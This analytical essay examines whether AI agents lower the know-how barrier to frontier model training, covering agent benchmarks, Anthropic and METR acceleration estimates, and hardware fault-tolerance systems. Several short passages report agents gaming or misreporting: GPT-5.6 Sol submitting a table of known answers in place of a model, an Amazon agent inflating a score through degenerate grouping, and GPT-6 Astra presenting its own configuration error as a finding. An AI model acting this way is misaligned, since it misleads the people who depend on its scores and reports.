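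Most of these procedures are familiar advice of the kind found in Hugging Face's playbook. The agents could presumably have recited much of it, but they did not reliably follow it until the software required it. In a test on one base model, the score was 32.6 with the full set of procedures and 26.7 with none. Removing only the logging and planning part lowered the score to 24.1, below the result with no procedures. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of practice tasks so that a model can learn the skill and no longer need the procedures.

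### When an attempt takes most of a day

An agent with ten hours can try several ideas, but training work at a company often allows only one attempt a day. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of agents working under those conditions at Amazon. They used AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's method, in which an AI model edits a training script, runs it, and keeps the change if a score improves. Karpathy's experiments took five minutes each. At Amazon, each attempt took 9 to 19 hours on several chips for one system and 6 to 52 minutes on one chip for another. An attempt on the first system cost about 760 times as much as one on the second. Both systems learn numerical descriptions of books for recommendations, so neither trains a language model.

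Both systems showed the same weaknesses across more than 220 experiments. In the more expensive system, 18 per cent of attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the idea under test, such as running out of memory. One bug left all but one chip idle for more than ten hours. The agents also repeated known mistakes. The cheaper system's agent was told not to train for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because doing so caused overfitting, but it tried this at least six more times, reasoning that circumstances had changed.

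Agents also kept adjusting designs that had stopped improving, and they proposed a 15-hour run as readily as a half-hour one. In the cheaper system, an agent raised its score by making groups of similar books smaller and smaller, until many contained only one book, without checking whether the score still measured anything useful.

Chandran and colleagues fixed part of this by adding more agents with narrow jobs. One corrected each script before it ran and caught 14 bugs on its first use. Another intervened only when progress stalled, and its most valuable instruction was that the problem lay in the input data rather than the model. The score was how often six recommendations included the customer's next purchase. Human engineers had reached 3.79 per cent with four engineer-weeks of work. A single agent stalled at 4.17 per cent, adding the script-fixing agent raised the score to 5.48, and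 the full team peaked at 6.90 (6.18 on average over 11 dates). Because the researchers added the agents one after another, some of the rise may have come simply from more attempts.

This is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring the practised know-how of sensing when a direction is exhausted or an experiment isn't worth running. The single agent was poor at both. But a second AI model with a more limited task supplied some of the missing judgement, so the weakness may lie partly in how people set agents up. *Athanor* (2026) reports a similarly narrow search in post-training. It cites an analysis showing that agents on PostTrainBench rarely change strategy between training attempts, and the agents in its own team all settled on the same training data.

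### How far a published paper takes an agent

A follower often has only a paper to work from. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a paper helps by having agents try to rebuild three AI tools used in biology. The agents had the original training data, 12 hours on one chip and no internet. Some received the full paper and others only its abstract.

On the simplest tool, all four agents roughly matched the original on the chosen measure, and they did as well with the abstract as with the full paper. The tool's developer never released the code, so the agents cannot have memorised it. On the next tool, having the full paper instead of the abstract raised each agent's score by 5 to 9 points, on a scale where 100 is the original's score. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101 with the abstract and 110 with the paper. On the most complex tool, Opus averaged 23 with the paper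 and Kimi K3 scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100, but it had submitted a table of known answers instead of a working model.

So for simple tools, the agents' general knowledge filled in nearly everything the abstract left out. The complex tool may have needed more than 12 hours on one chip, so the agents' failures don't prove that its paper was inadequate. Every task was also easier than copying DeepSeek's V4 because the agents were given the data, which is most of what the V4 report withholds.

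Agents were much weaker at such work in 2025. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible, which had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 and also produced the Muon optimiser. In 19 tasks, an agent started from one record and tried to reach the next. Its score was the fraction of the human speedup that it recovered:

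(t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Here t_old and t_new are the training times of the two records and t_agent is the agent's time. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 per cent. The best managed about 40 per cent when given pseudocode for the improvement, and 46 per cent when also given a text description and a short paper. When an agent had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60 per cent of the first speedup, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third.

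That last result is now the most outdated. In ForgeTrain, an agent raised the mixture-of-experts model's MFU from 18.4 per cent at the fourth accepted round to 27.6 per cent at the thirty-sixth, building on its own code throughout. Better models account for much of the improvement, but the gates also helped by preventing the agent from building on bad changes.

### Conventions that nobody wrote down

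In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents adding code to specialised software projects, including frameworks for reinforcement learning. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1 per cent of the tasks. Giving it all the code its answer depended on raised that rate by about a fifth. Letting it also explore the project and write its own summary of how things worked added very little.

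In one failed task, the project wrapped every user's question in a standard phrase before searching its stored texts. The stored texts needed the same phrase to match the questions properly, but this requirement appeared in no document or comment. The agent's code ran without an error but failed every test. The agent's log contains no sign that it suspected a missing requirement or looked for one.

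Agents gained more from practising on a project's code than from reading it. PRAXIS hides existing functions in a project, has the agent rewrite them, and shows it where its version behaves differently from the original. It stores the lessons and shows them to the agent whenever it opens related code. This raised the success rate to 32.1 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for a version that drew its lessons from the source code. With GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 16.0 to 42.8 per cent. The improvement was smallest on the reinforcement-learning frameworks, where the rate with the DeepSeek model rose from 18.9 to 22.6 per cent.

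These results make it harder to separate know-how that is merely unwritten from know-how that comes from practice. The conventions could have been written down, yet the agent learned more of them by working in the code than by reading it. Learning this way took few resources because every exercise came with a correct answer and each attempt was short. Outsiders can set up the same practice with Megatron-LM or SGLang, but not with a leading laboratory's private code.

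### From a few chips to tens of thousands

Some gains that agents make on a few chips carry over directly to a large cluster. A kernel that saves time on one chip saves it on every chip that runs the same operation. An agent can also develop the kernel on a few chips while the rest of the cluster does other work. That would ease the choice Marin faced each week between launching its 535B run and tuning the software further. If tuning doesn't delay the launch, even a 5 per cent speedup saves nearly four days of an 80-day run (80 − 80/1.05 ≈ 3.8).

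The results on communication between chips carry over less well to large runs. None of ForgeTrain's seven settings placed successive groups of a model's layers on different chips, and the speed tests used at most eight chips, or one server's worth. The agents therefore faced few of the choices that make a run on thousands of chips hard to plan. RSI Arena, a contest described in *Athanor*, goes somewhat further by having ten agents post-train the same 30-billion-parameter model on a shared cluster.

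Trials on a large cluster are expensive, but a large laboratory or a state could afford them. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour on 20,000 chips costs $40,000. ForgeTrain's agents needed roughly 12 to 20 rounds on H100s to overtake their references. If each round took an hour, 20 rounds on 20,000 chips would cost $800,000.

Short trials have a worse problem, which is that they miss rare faults. If a fault affects a fraction q of runs and strikes with probability p at each step of those runs, a trial of n steps reveals it with probability

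q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

A trial of 1,000 steps would catch the rare bug that Marin's team found before its launch (q = 0.1, p = 1/10,000) about 1 per cent of the time, and 20 independent trials would catch it about 17 per cent of the time. An agent that relies on trials this short would probably approve the faulty software. Longer trials would catch more, but the agent would then wait days instead of minutes for feedback, and Amazon's experience suggests that forgetting and poor judgement about cost become serious over such long waits.

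Agents are better placed to help with small experiments like those behind Marin's loss forecast, where feedback is quick and clear. They look less suited to the kind of open-ended search for problems that Dial made before the launch. The agents in PRAXIS did badly at that kind of task because they had no indication that there was anything to find.

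## Whether AI help replaces expertise or rewards it

Benchmarks mostly test agents working alone, but companies give agents to engineers. The effect on the know-how barrier depends on which engineers gain most. If AI help substitutes for expertise, newcomers gain most because the AI does work that only veterans could do before, and the barrier falls. If it complements expertise, it most helps people who already know what to ask for and which answers to trust, and the leaders' advantage grows.

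Suppose a veteran does four units of useful training work a week and a newcomer does one. An assistant that adds six units to each person's output brings them to 10 and 7, shrinking the veteran's advantage from 4 times to about 1.4 times. An assistant that instead multiplies the veteran's output by five and the newcomer's by two brings them to 20 and 2, widening the advantage to 10 times. In the earlier formula, gap = r × c, help for newcomers lowers the copying time c and help for the leaders raises the frontier's speed r, and both can happen at once.

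### Anthropic's figures on its own staff

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed public account of what AI does for a leading laboratory. Anthropic sells the model it praises, but it also gives reasons to discount most of its own numbers.

| Measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
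| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain |
| Staff's estimates of their own output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times (median of 130 people) | Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower |
| Speedup of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how slow the starting code is |
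| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Claude judged the sessions |

The staff estimates are probably the weakest of these. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it was poor evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026).

The 52-fold speedup is the most striking figure, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. ForgeTrain's agents gained only 5 to 9 per cent over heavily tuned software, which had little waste left to remove. Agents therefore help most where the code is slowest, which is more likely to be at a newcomer than at Anthropic.

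Claude's output has also moved the bottleneck to code review, where Anthropic's engineers now struggle to keep up. An automated reviewer helps, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site. People still have to catch the rest, so a company with many engineers who can judge unfamiliar training code can use more of the code its agents write.

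### Tracing the cause of a crash

Claude diagnosed a failure at Anthropic after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little information. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

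Finding such a fault is a standard example of know-how gained through practice, but the engineer supplied hardly any of it here. A newcomer with the same model and access might well have got the same answer.

But the fault was also well suited to a patient search. The crashes made it obvious that something was wrong, the upgrade was an obvious place to start looking, and every test gave a clear result. Tens of thousands of jobs were affected, so most must have been far smaller than a frontier training run, and tests probably took little compute. An engineer whose single large run goes wrong after three weeks can't try the settings one by one. Marin's team had to choose a few of many plausible remedies for its loss spikes, and most of the ones it chose failed.

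Anthropic has tested that kind of choice more systematically. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Several models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent.

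These figures give a rough idea of who should take the advice. If a fraction x of a person's decisions are of the unhelpful kind, the model's suggestion is better with probability

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x)

which is more than half only if x is above about 0.68. An experienced researcher surely goes wrong less often than that, but a beginner may not. By this measure AI judgement was already worth more to novices than to veterans in the spring of 2026, though a novice is also less able to spot the bad suggestions.

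### From eight times the code to a faster laboratory

Code is only part of research, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated in July 2026 what the figure implies for each researcher's output. He used a standard economic formula in which output depends on the amount of code and the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing:

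output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa assumes is half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa argues that extra code is useful even if thinking may be a bottleneck. His reason is that researchers who were stuck on thinking would have moved their time away from coding and would not have produced eight times as much code. If the two kinds of work could not replace each other at all, code output could at most have doubled. When he varied how easily one can replace the other over a wide range, his estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. That stability is partly luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to this assumption when code has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold increase.

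Kwa's own caveats matter more. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 puts the real increase in code at about 4.4 times. If AI also speeds up important code less than trivial code, the gain per researcher drops to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Researchers may also be writing tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

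When Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April 2026, it put AI's effect on its overall progress "well short of" a sustained doubling. Kwa sees no contradiction, because research also needs chips for experiments. He borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, in which

overall speedup = labour speedup^0.55 × compute growth^0.45

If a laboratory's compute stays the same, making its researchers 2.83 times as productive makes the laboratory 1.77 times as fast. To double its speed, the researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive. Newcomers face the same limit, because their experiments also need chips, which a coding agent cannot supply.

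Anthropic's April statement is now out of date. METR's staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and AI help tentatively accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic's own view had moved in the same direction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that the speedup was not yet a factor of 2, while its private estimate was just below 2.

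*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers' work would have to go for the pace of AI progress to double. Part of that progress comes from extra chips, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If finding methods depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, the labour speedup is the square of that, or four to nine times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version.

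METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check the central claim. If Anthropic's reason is sincere, the company believes its records still contain know-how its rivals lack.

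Followers would have to cut their copying time by 29 per cent to keep the capability gap from growing if the frontier now moves 1.4 times as fast, and by half if it moves twice as fast. Open-weight models have not steadily reduced the number of months they lag behind, so the leaders' use of AI has probably widened the capability gap.

### Who gets most from a coding agent

Figures from a single leading laboratory can't show whether experts gain more than newcomers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes a much larger sample of about 400,000 sessions, in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating depends on the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar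 programming language counts as a beginner. An able programmer who had never trained a model would presumably count as one too.

| Outcome of the session | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Success with hard evidence after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
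| Abandoned after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These rates compare people doing similar work of similar value in the same month. A background in programming made much less difference than knowledge of the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. This is partly because users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Experts also got more from each prompt, which typically led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's.

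Most of the benefit of expertise comes from moving from novice to intermediate, and deep mastery adds little. For AI training, this would mean that a group needs a working grasp of the subject to use agents well, but doesn't need a team of veterans. Published recipes and Hugging Face's playbook are good sources for learning that much.

However, the study cannot show who gained most from AI, because it has no data on how the same people would have done without AI. If novices would have succeeded 1 per cent of the time on their own and experts 25 per cent, the novices gained more despite their lower success rate. Claude also judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made the user look more expert. And Anthropic could not observe whether anybody later used the code.

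### When the agent is wrong

Experience matters most when an agent makes a mistake that looks like a result. Epoch AI tests for this by giving models work that its own staff do regularly and grading the output as it would an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 test used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested in November met the standard for an employee either.

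The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher who saw that many blank answers would suspect the set-up, but a newcomer might not. If the experiment had been an ablation for a training run, the team could have rejected a good setting because of this mistake.

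The need for such supervision is shrinking task by task. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

So agents increasingly replace the skill of carrying out training work, but people who can judge that work still get more out of them. Agents help newcomers most in repeating an old result, because newcomers can check their work against the original model's published scores. At the frontier there is no earlier result to check against, so the leaders' judgement keeps more of its value.

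An Anthropic experiment illustrates the difference. AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of production size, but a newcomer relying only on the score would have thought the problem solved.

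### How long outsiders wait for the best models

Leading developers can also use their new models before newcomers can. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview when the company surveyed them in March 2026. In April Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, mainly to find flaws in important software. Other customers got Claude Fable 5 in June, which Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* describes as the first publicly available model of the same class. These customers therefore waited about three months longer than Anthropic's staff, and possibly more.

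Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a three-month head start lets the leaders' staff delegate tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(3/4)). A group that has to rely on open-weight models, perhaps because no American company will accept it as a customer, is another four to six months behind. Its agents could handle tasks only a third to a fifth as long as those the leaders delegate. A thief who took the weights of an unreleased model would not have to wait for that model's release.

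Restrictions on released models matter less for training work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the public Fable 5.2 and the more restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, mainly on biology and cybersecurity. Someone who wants help with a training engine or a data pipeline should therefore lose little by using the public version.

Unreleased models are a bigger advantage. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests in the first half of the year on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see from its public models alone. The company earlier estimated that acceleration at about 1.7 times, and its latest internal models raise the estimate to about 1.9.

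### Whether companies will keep research models to themselves

The wait could become much longer if companies stopped selling the models that are best at AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. According to the abstract, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In the results section, which counts only the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention.

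The most common argument for keeping such models in-house, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling them would speed up competitors. In ten interviews, researchers pointed out that chips serving customers cannot run the company's own experiments. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned the risk that others would copy or distil the model.

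The main opposing argument, also made in ten interviews, was that laboratories have to raise billions of dollars a year and need growing revenue to show investors. A few researchers doubted that a company could keep its advantage even if it tried, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. A company can also take a middle course by keeping its strongest model to itself and selling a cheaper one distilled from it.

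The sample is small and far from random, as only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. The interviews also took place before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code. Since then, financial pressure seems to have been the stronger influence, because Anthropic has kept releasing models that are very good at AI research, though its own staff have used them first. That could change as the models improve. If a model doubles the pace of a company's research, the company gives up more progress than before for every chip it uses to serve customers, and it would have to charge them more to make up for it.

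## Hardware failures and recovery on tens of thousands of chips

One chip may run for years without trouble, but a cluster of 16,000 has a failure every few hours, and each failure normally halts the whole training run, even if the code has no bugs. Engineers at the companies with the largest clusters have learned to keep these halts short. Most published recipes hardly cover this skill, and a team can practise it fully only on a cluster of the same size.

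### Why one broken chip stops the others

In synchronous training, all the chips finish a step before any of them starts the next. At the end of each step they add up their gradients, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. They often do this in a ring, where each chip receives a partial sum from one neighbour, adds its own gradients and passes the result on. If one chip stops sending data, the next chip has to wait, then the one after that, and so on round the ring. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a stall can spread through an entire cluster at ByteDance within a few hundred milliseconds.

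Every chip then shows the same symptom of waiting for the network. At ByteDance, a defective GPU froze a run without producing an error message on any machine. The communication software timed out after ten minutes and the job ended, but the engineers still didn't know which machine was faulty. They had to train a small GPT-2 model on several machines for more than six hours before the fault appeared again.

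### The steps of a recovery

Two papers give unusually detailed timings for what happens next. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust.

| Step | What has to happen | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
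| Detection | Software notices that the run has stopped | 2 to 60 seconds with ByteRobust's checks, 10 minutes or more if it waits for a timeout |
| Isolation | Software or an engineer finds the faulty server | Seconds with Meta's analysis tool, over an hour and a half for one hang that ByteDance diagnosed by hand |
| Replacement | A healthy server takes its place | Up to 5 minutes at Meta if the job gives back all its chips and asks for new ones, much less with spares in reserve |
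| Reconnection | The chips open connections to one another again | 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs at Meta, about 200 seconds for 98,000 |
| Reloading | Every server restarts its program and loads the last checkpoint | Roughly constant with size, but the first step afterwards can take several minutes instead of 20 seconds |
| Repeating lost work | The run redoes the steps since that checkpoint | On average, half the time between checkpoints |

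Reconnection time depends heavily on the software. Meta achieved its 200 seconds with its own modified version of NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that setting up communication with ordinary software can take over 1,000 seconds on only 2,048 GPUs. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a newcomer could easily wait five times as long as Meta on a cluster a fiftieth of the size.

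If the whole run stands still during a recovery, the share of time it spends on useful training is

effective share = 1 − (stall per failure ÷ time between failures)

Doubling the number of chips in a cluster halves the time between failures, and reconnecting the chips after each failure takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs and the stall at about 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it. The effective share of the cluster's time is then 1 − 10/18, or 44 per cent.

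That figure leaves out work repeated after failures. Meta's system normally saves to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes of training. A synchronous run on that schedule would often fail before its next checkpoint, so it would have to save much more often to make steady progress.

### Restarting one replica instead of the whole run

Meta's solution, FT-HSDP, divides the cluster into replicas. Each replica is a group of thousands of GPUs that holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. In the main test, 98,000 H100s across four buildings formed 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. The chips within a replica still depend on one another constantly, but the replicas only need to exchange gradients, about once every 20 seconds.

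When a GPU fails, its replica stops responding, and the other replicas detect this after a 60-second timeout. They establish a shared list of healthy replicas, form a new ring from it and repeat the interrupted step. Training then continues with 11 replicas while the twelfth gets a replacement server and restarts.

NCCL could not do this because it fixes the members of a group when the group starts, and because it runs mainly on the GPU, which is poorly suited to deciding which errors to retry and which to treat as fatal. Meta's engineers wrote a new protocol for the exchange between replicas that handles these decisions on each server's CPU and uses the GPU to move the data. It was about as fast as NCCL in their measurements.

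The returning replica also has to catch up with the others, which have been training without it. If g₁ to g₁₂ are the replicas' gradients, the weights after step n are

θ_{n+1} = update(θ_n, g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₂)

While the healthy replicas train on step n, the returning replica copies the weights θ_n and the optimiser state from their memory. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the same gradient sum as the other replicas and applies the same update, so it also arrives at θ_{n+1}. The healthy replicas therefore don't have to wait for it to redo the steps it missed. It later resumes its own share of the data where it left off.

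With this method the stall drops to about 3 minutes. The simple formula would give 83 per cent, but the run is also one replica short for the other 7 minutes of the repair, so the effective share is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The 3-minute total is partly a projection. When the engineers deliberately killed a replica, the run stopped for about 3 minutes, and it lost roughly another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. The first stall included two unexpected delays of 45 seconds each. The team found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test at full size, and the 3-minute total seems to assume that the fixes work. With the delays as measured, the same calculation gives about 72 per cent.

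One delay came from a bug, and the other from equipment that Meta had added to solve an earlier problem. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) had described how a data centre's power demand can change instantly by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs pause together. Meta later added a power smoother to soften such changes, but in the 98,000-GPU test the failure triggered the smoother, which delayed the recovery. An outsider who copied both ideas from Meta's papers might well have run into the same conflict, and would now know to look for it.

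The test was short, and Meta ran it once. To check whether losing replicas harms the model, the team trained small mixture-of-experts models on 256 GPUs and removed replicas at various rates. Final quality was the same as in a run with no replicas removed. Progress fluctuated more during training, but the engineers reduced the fluctuations by multiplying the learning rate by √(healthy replicas ÷ all replicas). They acknowledge that results from 256 GPUs may not hold for 98,000, but almost nobody can afford repeated experiments at full size.

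### Eighteen minutes or fifty

The case for such an elaborate system depends on how often the hardware fails, and the published figures differ. The table converts several of them to a common rate, assuming eight GPUs per server. The figures for two older models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, come from a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

| Run | GPUs | Reported failures | Time between failures | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
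|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 a week | 3.5 to 7 days | 3 to 6 |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | about 8 hours | about 23 |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | about 2.5 hours | 2.3 |
| Meta's figure for a larger cluster | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 6.4 |

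Meta's rate fell from each run to the next up to 32,000 GPUs, as we would expect if its engineers were learning, though the definitions vary and the two weeks recorded for OPT-175B may have been unusually bad. Faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause of interruptions, was fourth in the later job because Meta had dealt with particular faults and removed misbehaving GPUs quickly. Memory chips attached to the GPUs had become the main problem. A firmware bug that switched storage drives to read-only mode had also become a noticeable cause, so some of what a team learns about one generation of hardware does not help with the next.

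At 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (12,500 servers) would have about 29 failures a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues never explain why they use 18 minutes. They attribute the number to "estimates from our studies" in one place and to production data in another. A higher failure rate is plausible, because a run across several buildings depends on more network equipment and a new cluster may fail more often at first, but the paper gives neither reason.

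If a failure occurred every 50 minutes, a cluster using the old method, with its 10-minute stall, would spend 80 per cent of its time training. That matches what FT-HSDP achieves at the higher failure rate. At the lower rate, FT-HSDP would raise the share to about 93 per cent. The 13-point gain would still be worth having, since it is equivalent to 13,000 GPUs on a 100,000-GPU cluster, but a group without FT-HSDP could train on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

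Older methods worked well on smaller clusters. During the 54 days that Meta documented, the Llama 3 run spent over 90 per cent of its time on useful training. Automatic systems handled all but three of its interruptions without significant human help. The later job on 32,000 GPUs reached 95 to 97 per cent with ordinary synchronous recovery.

### Removing suspects before finding the cause

ByteRobust achieved 97 per cent effective training time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance's engineers did this mainly by separating restarting the run from diagnosing the failure, two jobs that people usually do together.

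Small programs on every server check the network every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 and the operating system every 2. If a check clearly points to one server, ByteRobust removes it at once, though it tolerates a first network alert because many network faults clear up by themselves. If the checks don't clearly identify a faulty server, ByteRobust runs hardware tests and restarts the job if they find nothing. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code. Over 19 very large jobs, removing servers based on the live checks resolved 33 per cent of failures, restarting resolved 23 per cent and returning to older code resolved 9 per cent. About 1 per cent needed the most elaborate search.

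Hangs need a different approach, since every server appears to be stuck. ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each process, which lists the functions the process is running. Most traces look the same, so the software picks out the ones that differ, identifies the group of servers they have in common and removes the whole group. A group might contain eight servers, of which only one or two are faulty. In one case ByteRobust replaced six servers with spares and restarted training. Days of background tests then found defective GPU cores in two of the removed servers. If the engineers had insisted on finding the cause before restarting, 9,600 GPUs might have stood idle for days.

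The spares are warm standbys, servers that have already passed their health checks, loaded the software and gone into a low-power sleep. To decide how many it needs, ByteDance estimates each server's daily chance of failing from past records and chooses the smallest k for which

P(at most k of N servers fail together) ≥ 0.99

A job on 1,024 servers has only 4 standby servers. Activating standbys instead of restarting the job from scratch made recovery up to 11 times as fast.

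ByteRobust also avoids most repeated work. Each server saves its state in its own memory at every step and sends a copy to another server. The two servers never share a group, because ByteRobust may remove an entire group at once and would otherwise lose both copies. Saving this often slows training by less than 1 per cent.

Engineers also interrupt runs to change the code or data, and these restarts made up about 17 per cent of all recorded incidents on ByteDance's clusters. ByteRobust can apply such a change without rebuilding the servers' software, which cuts the time needed on 16,384 GPUs from 768 seconds to 65. It saves less urgent changes for the next failure, when the run has to stop anyway. The improvements engineers made this way made up for the lost time. By the end of the three-month run, they had made the training code 1.25 times as efficient as at the start, and in a one-month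 run of a mixture-of-experts model they made it 1.58 times as efficient.

The mixture-of-experts run also had more frequent incidents, with 125 in one month compared with 175 in three months for a conventional model on a cluster of the same size. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the custom code that mixture-of-experts models need, whereas the conventional design has had years of public debugging. Problems also increased when the team first used a new feature for long documents. A group trying to match the frontier therefore has to use new code that fails more often than the code for older designs, which other people have already debugged.

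### Letting parts of a run drift apart

In FT-HSDP, the replicas still have to synchronize at every step. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that requirement by splitting the cluster into learners that each have their own copy of the model and never wait for one another. A separate program called the syncer keeps a master copy of the weights on ordinary processors, which fail less often than accelerators.

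At every step the syncer collects one of 24 pieces of the model from whichever learners have reported in time. In simplified form, it works out how far they have moved on average from the master copy,

Δ = Σ w_m (Θ − θ_m) / Σ w_m

where θ_m is learner m's version of the piece and w_m is larger for learners that have processed more data since the last exchange. The syncer treats Δ as if it were a gradient, updates the master copy and sends the new piece back. A learner that has broken down gets a weight of zero, and the others carry on. A learner that returns copies its state from a healthy one.

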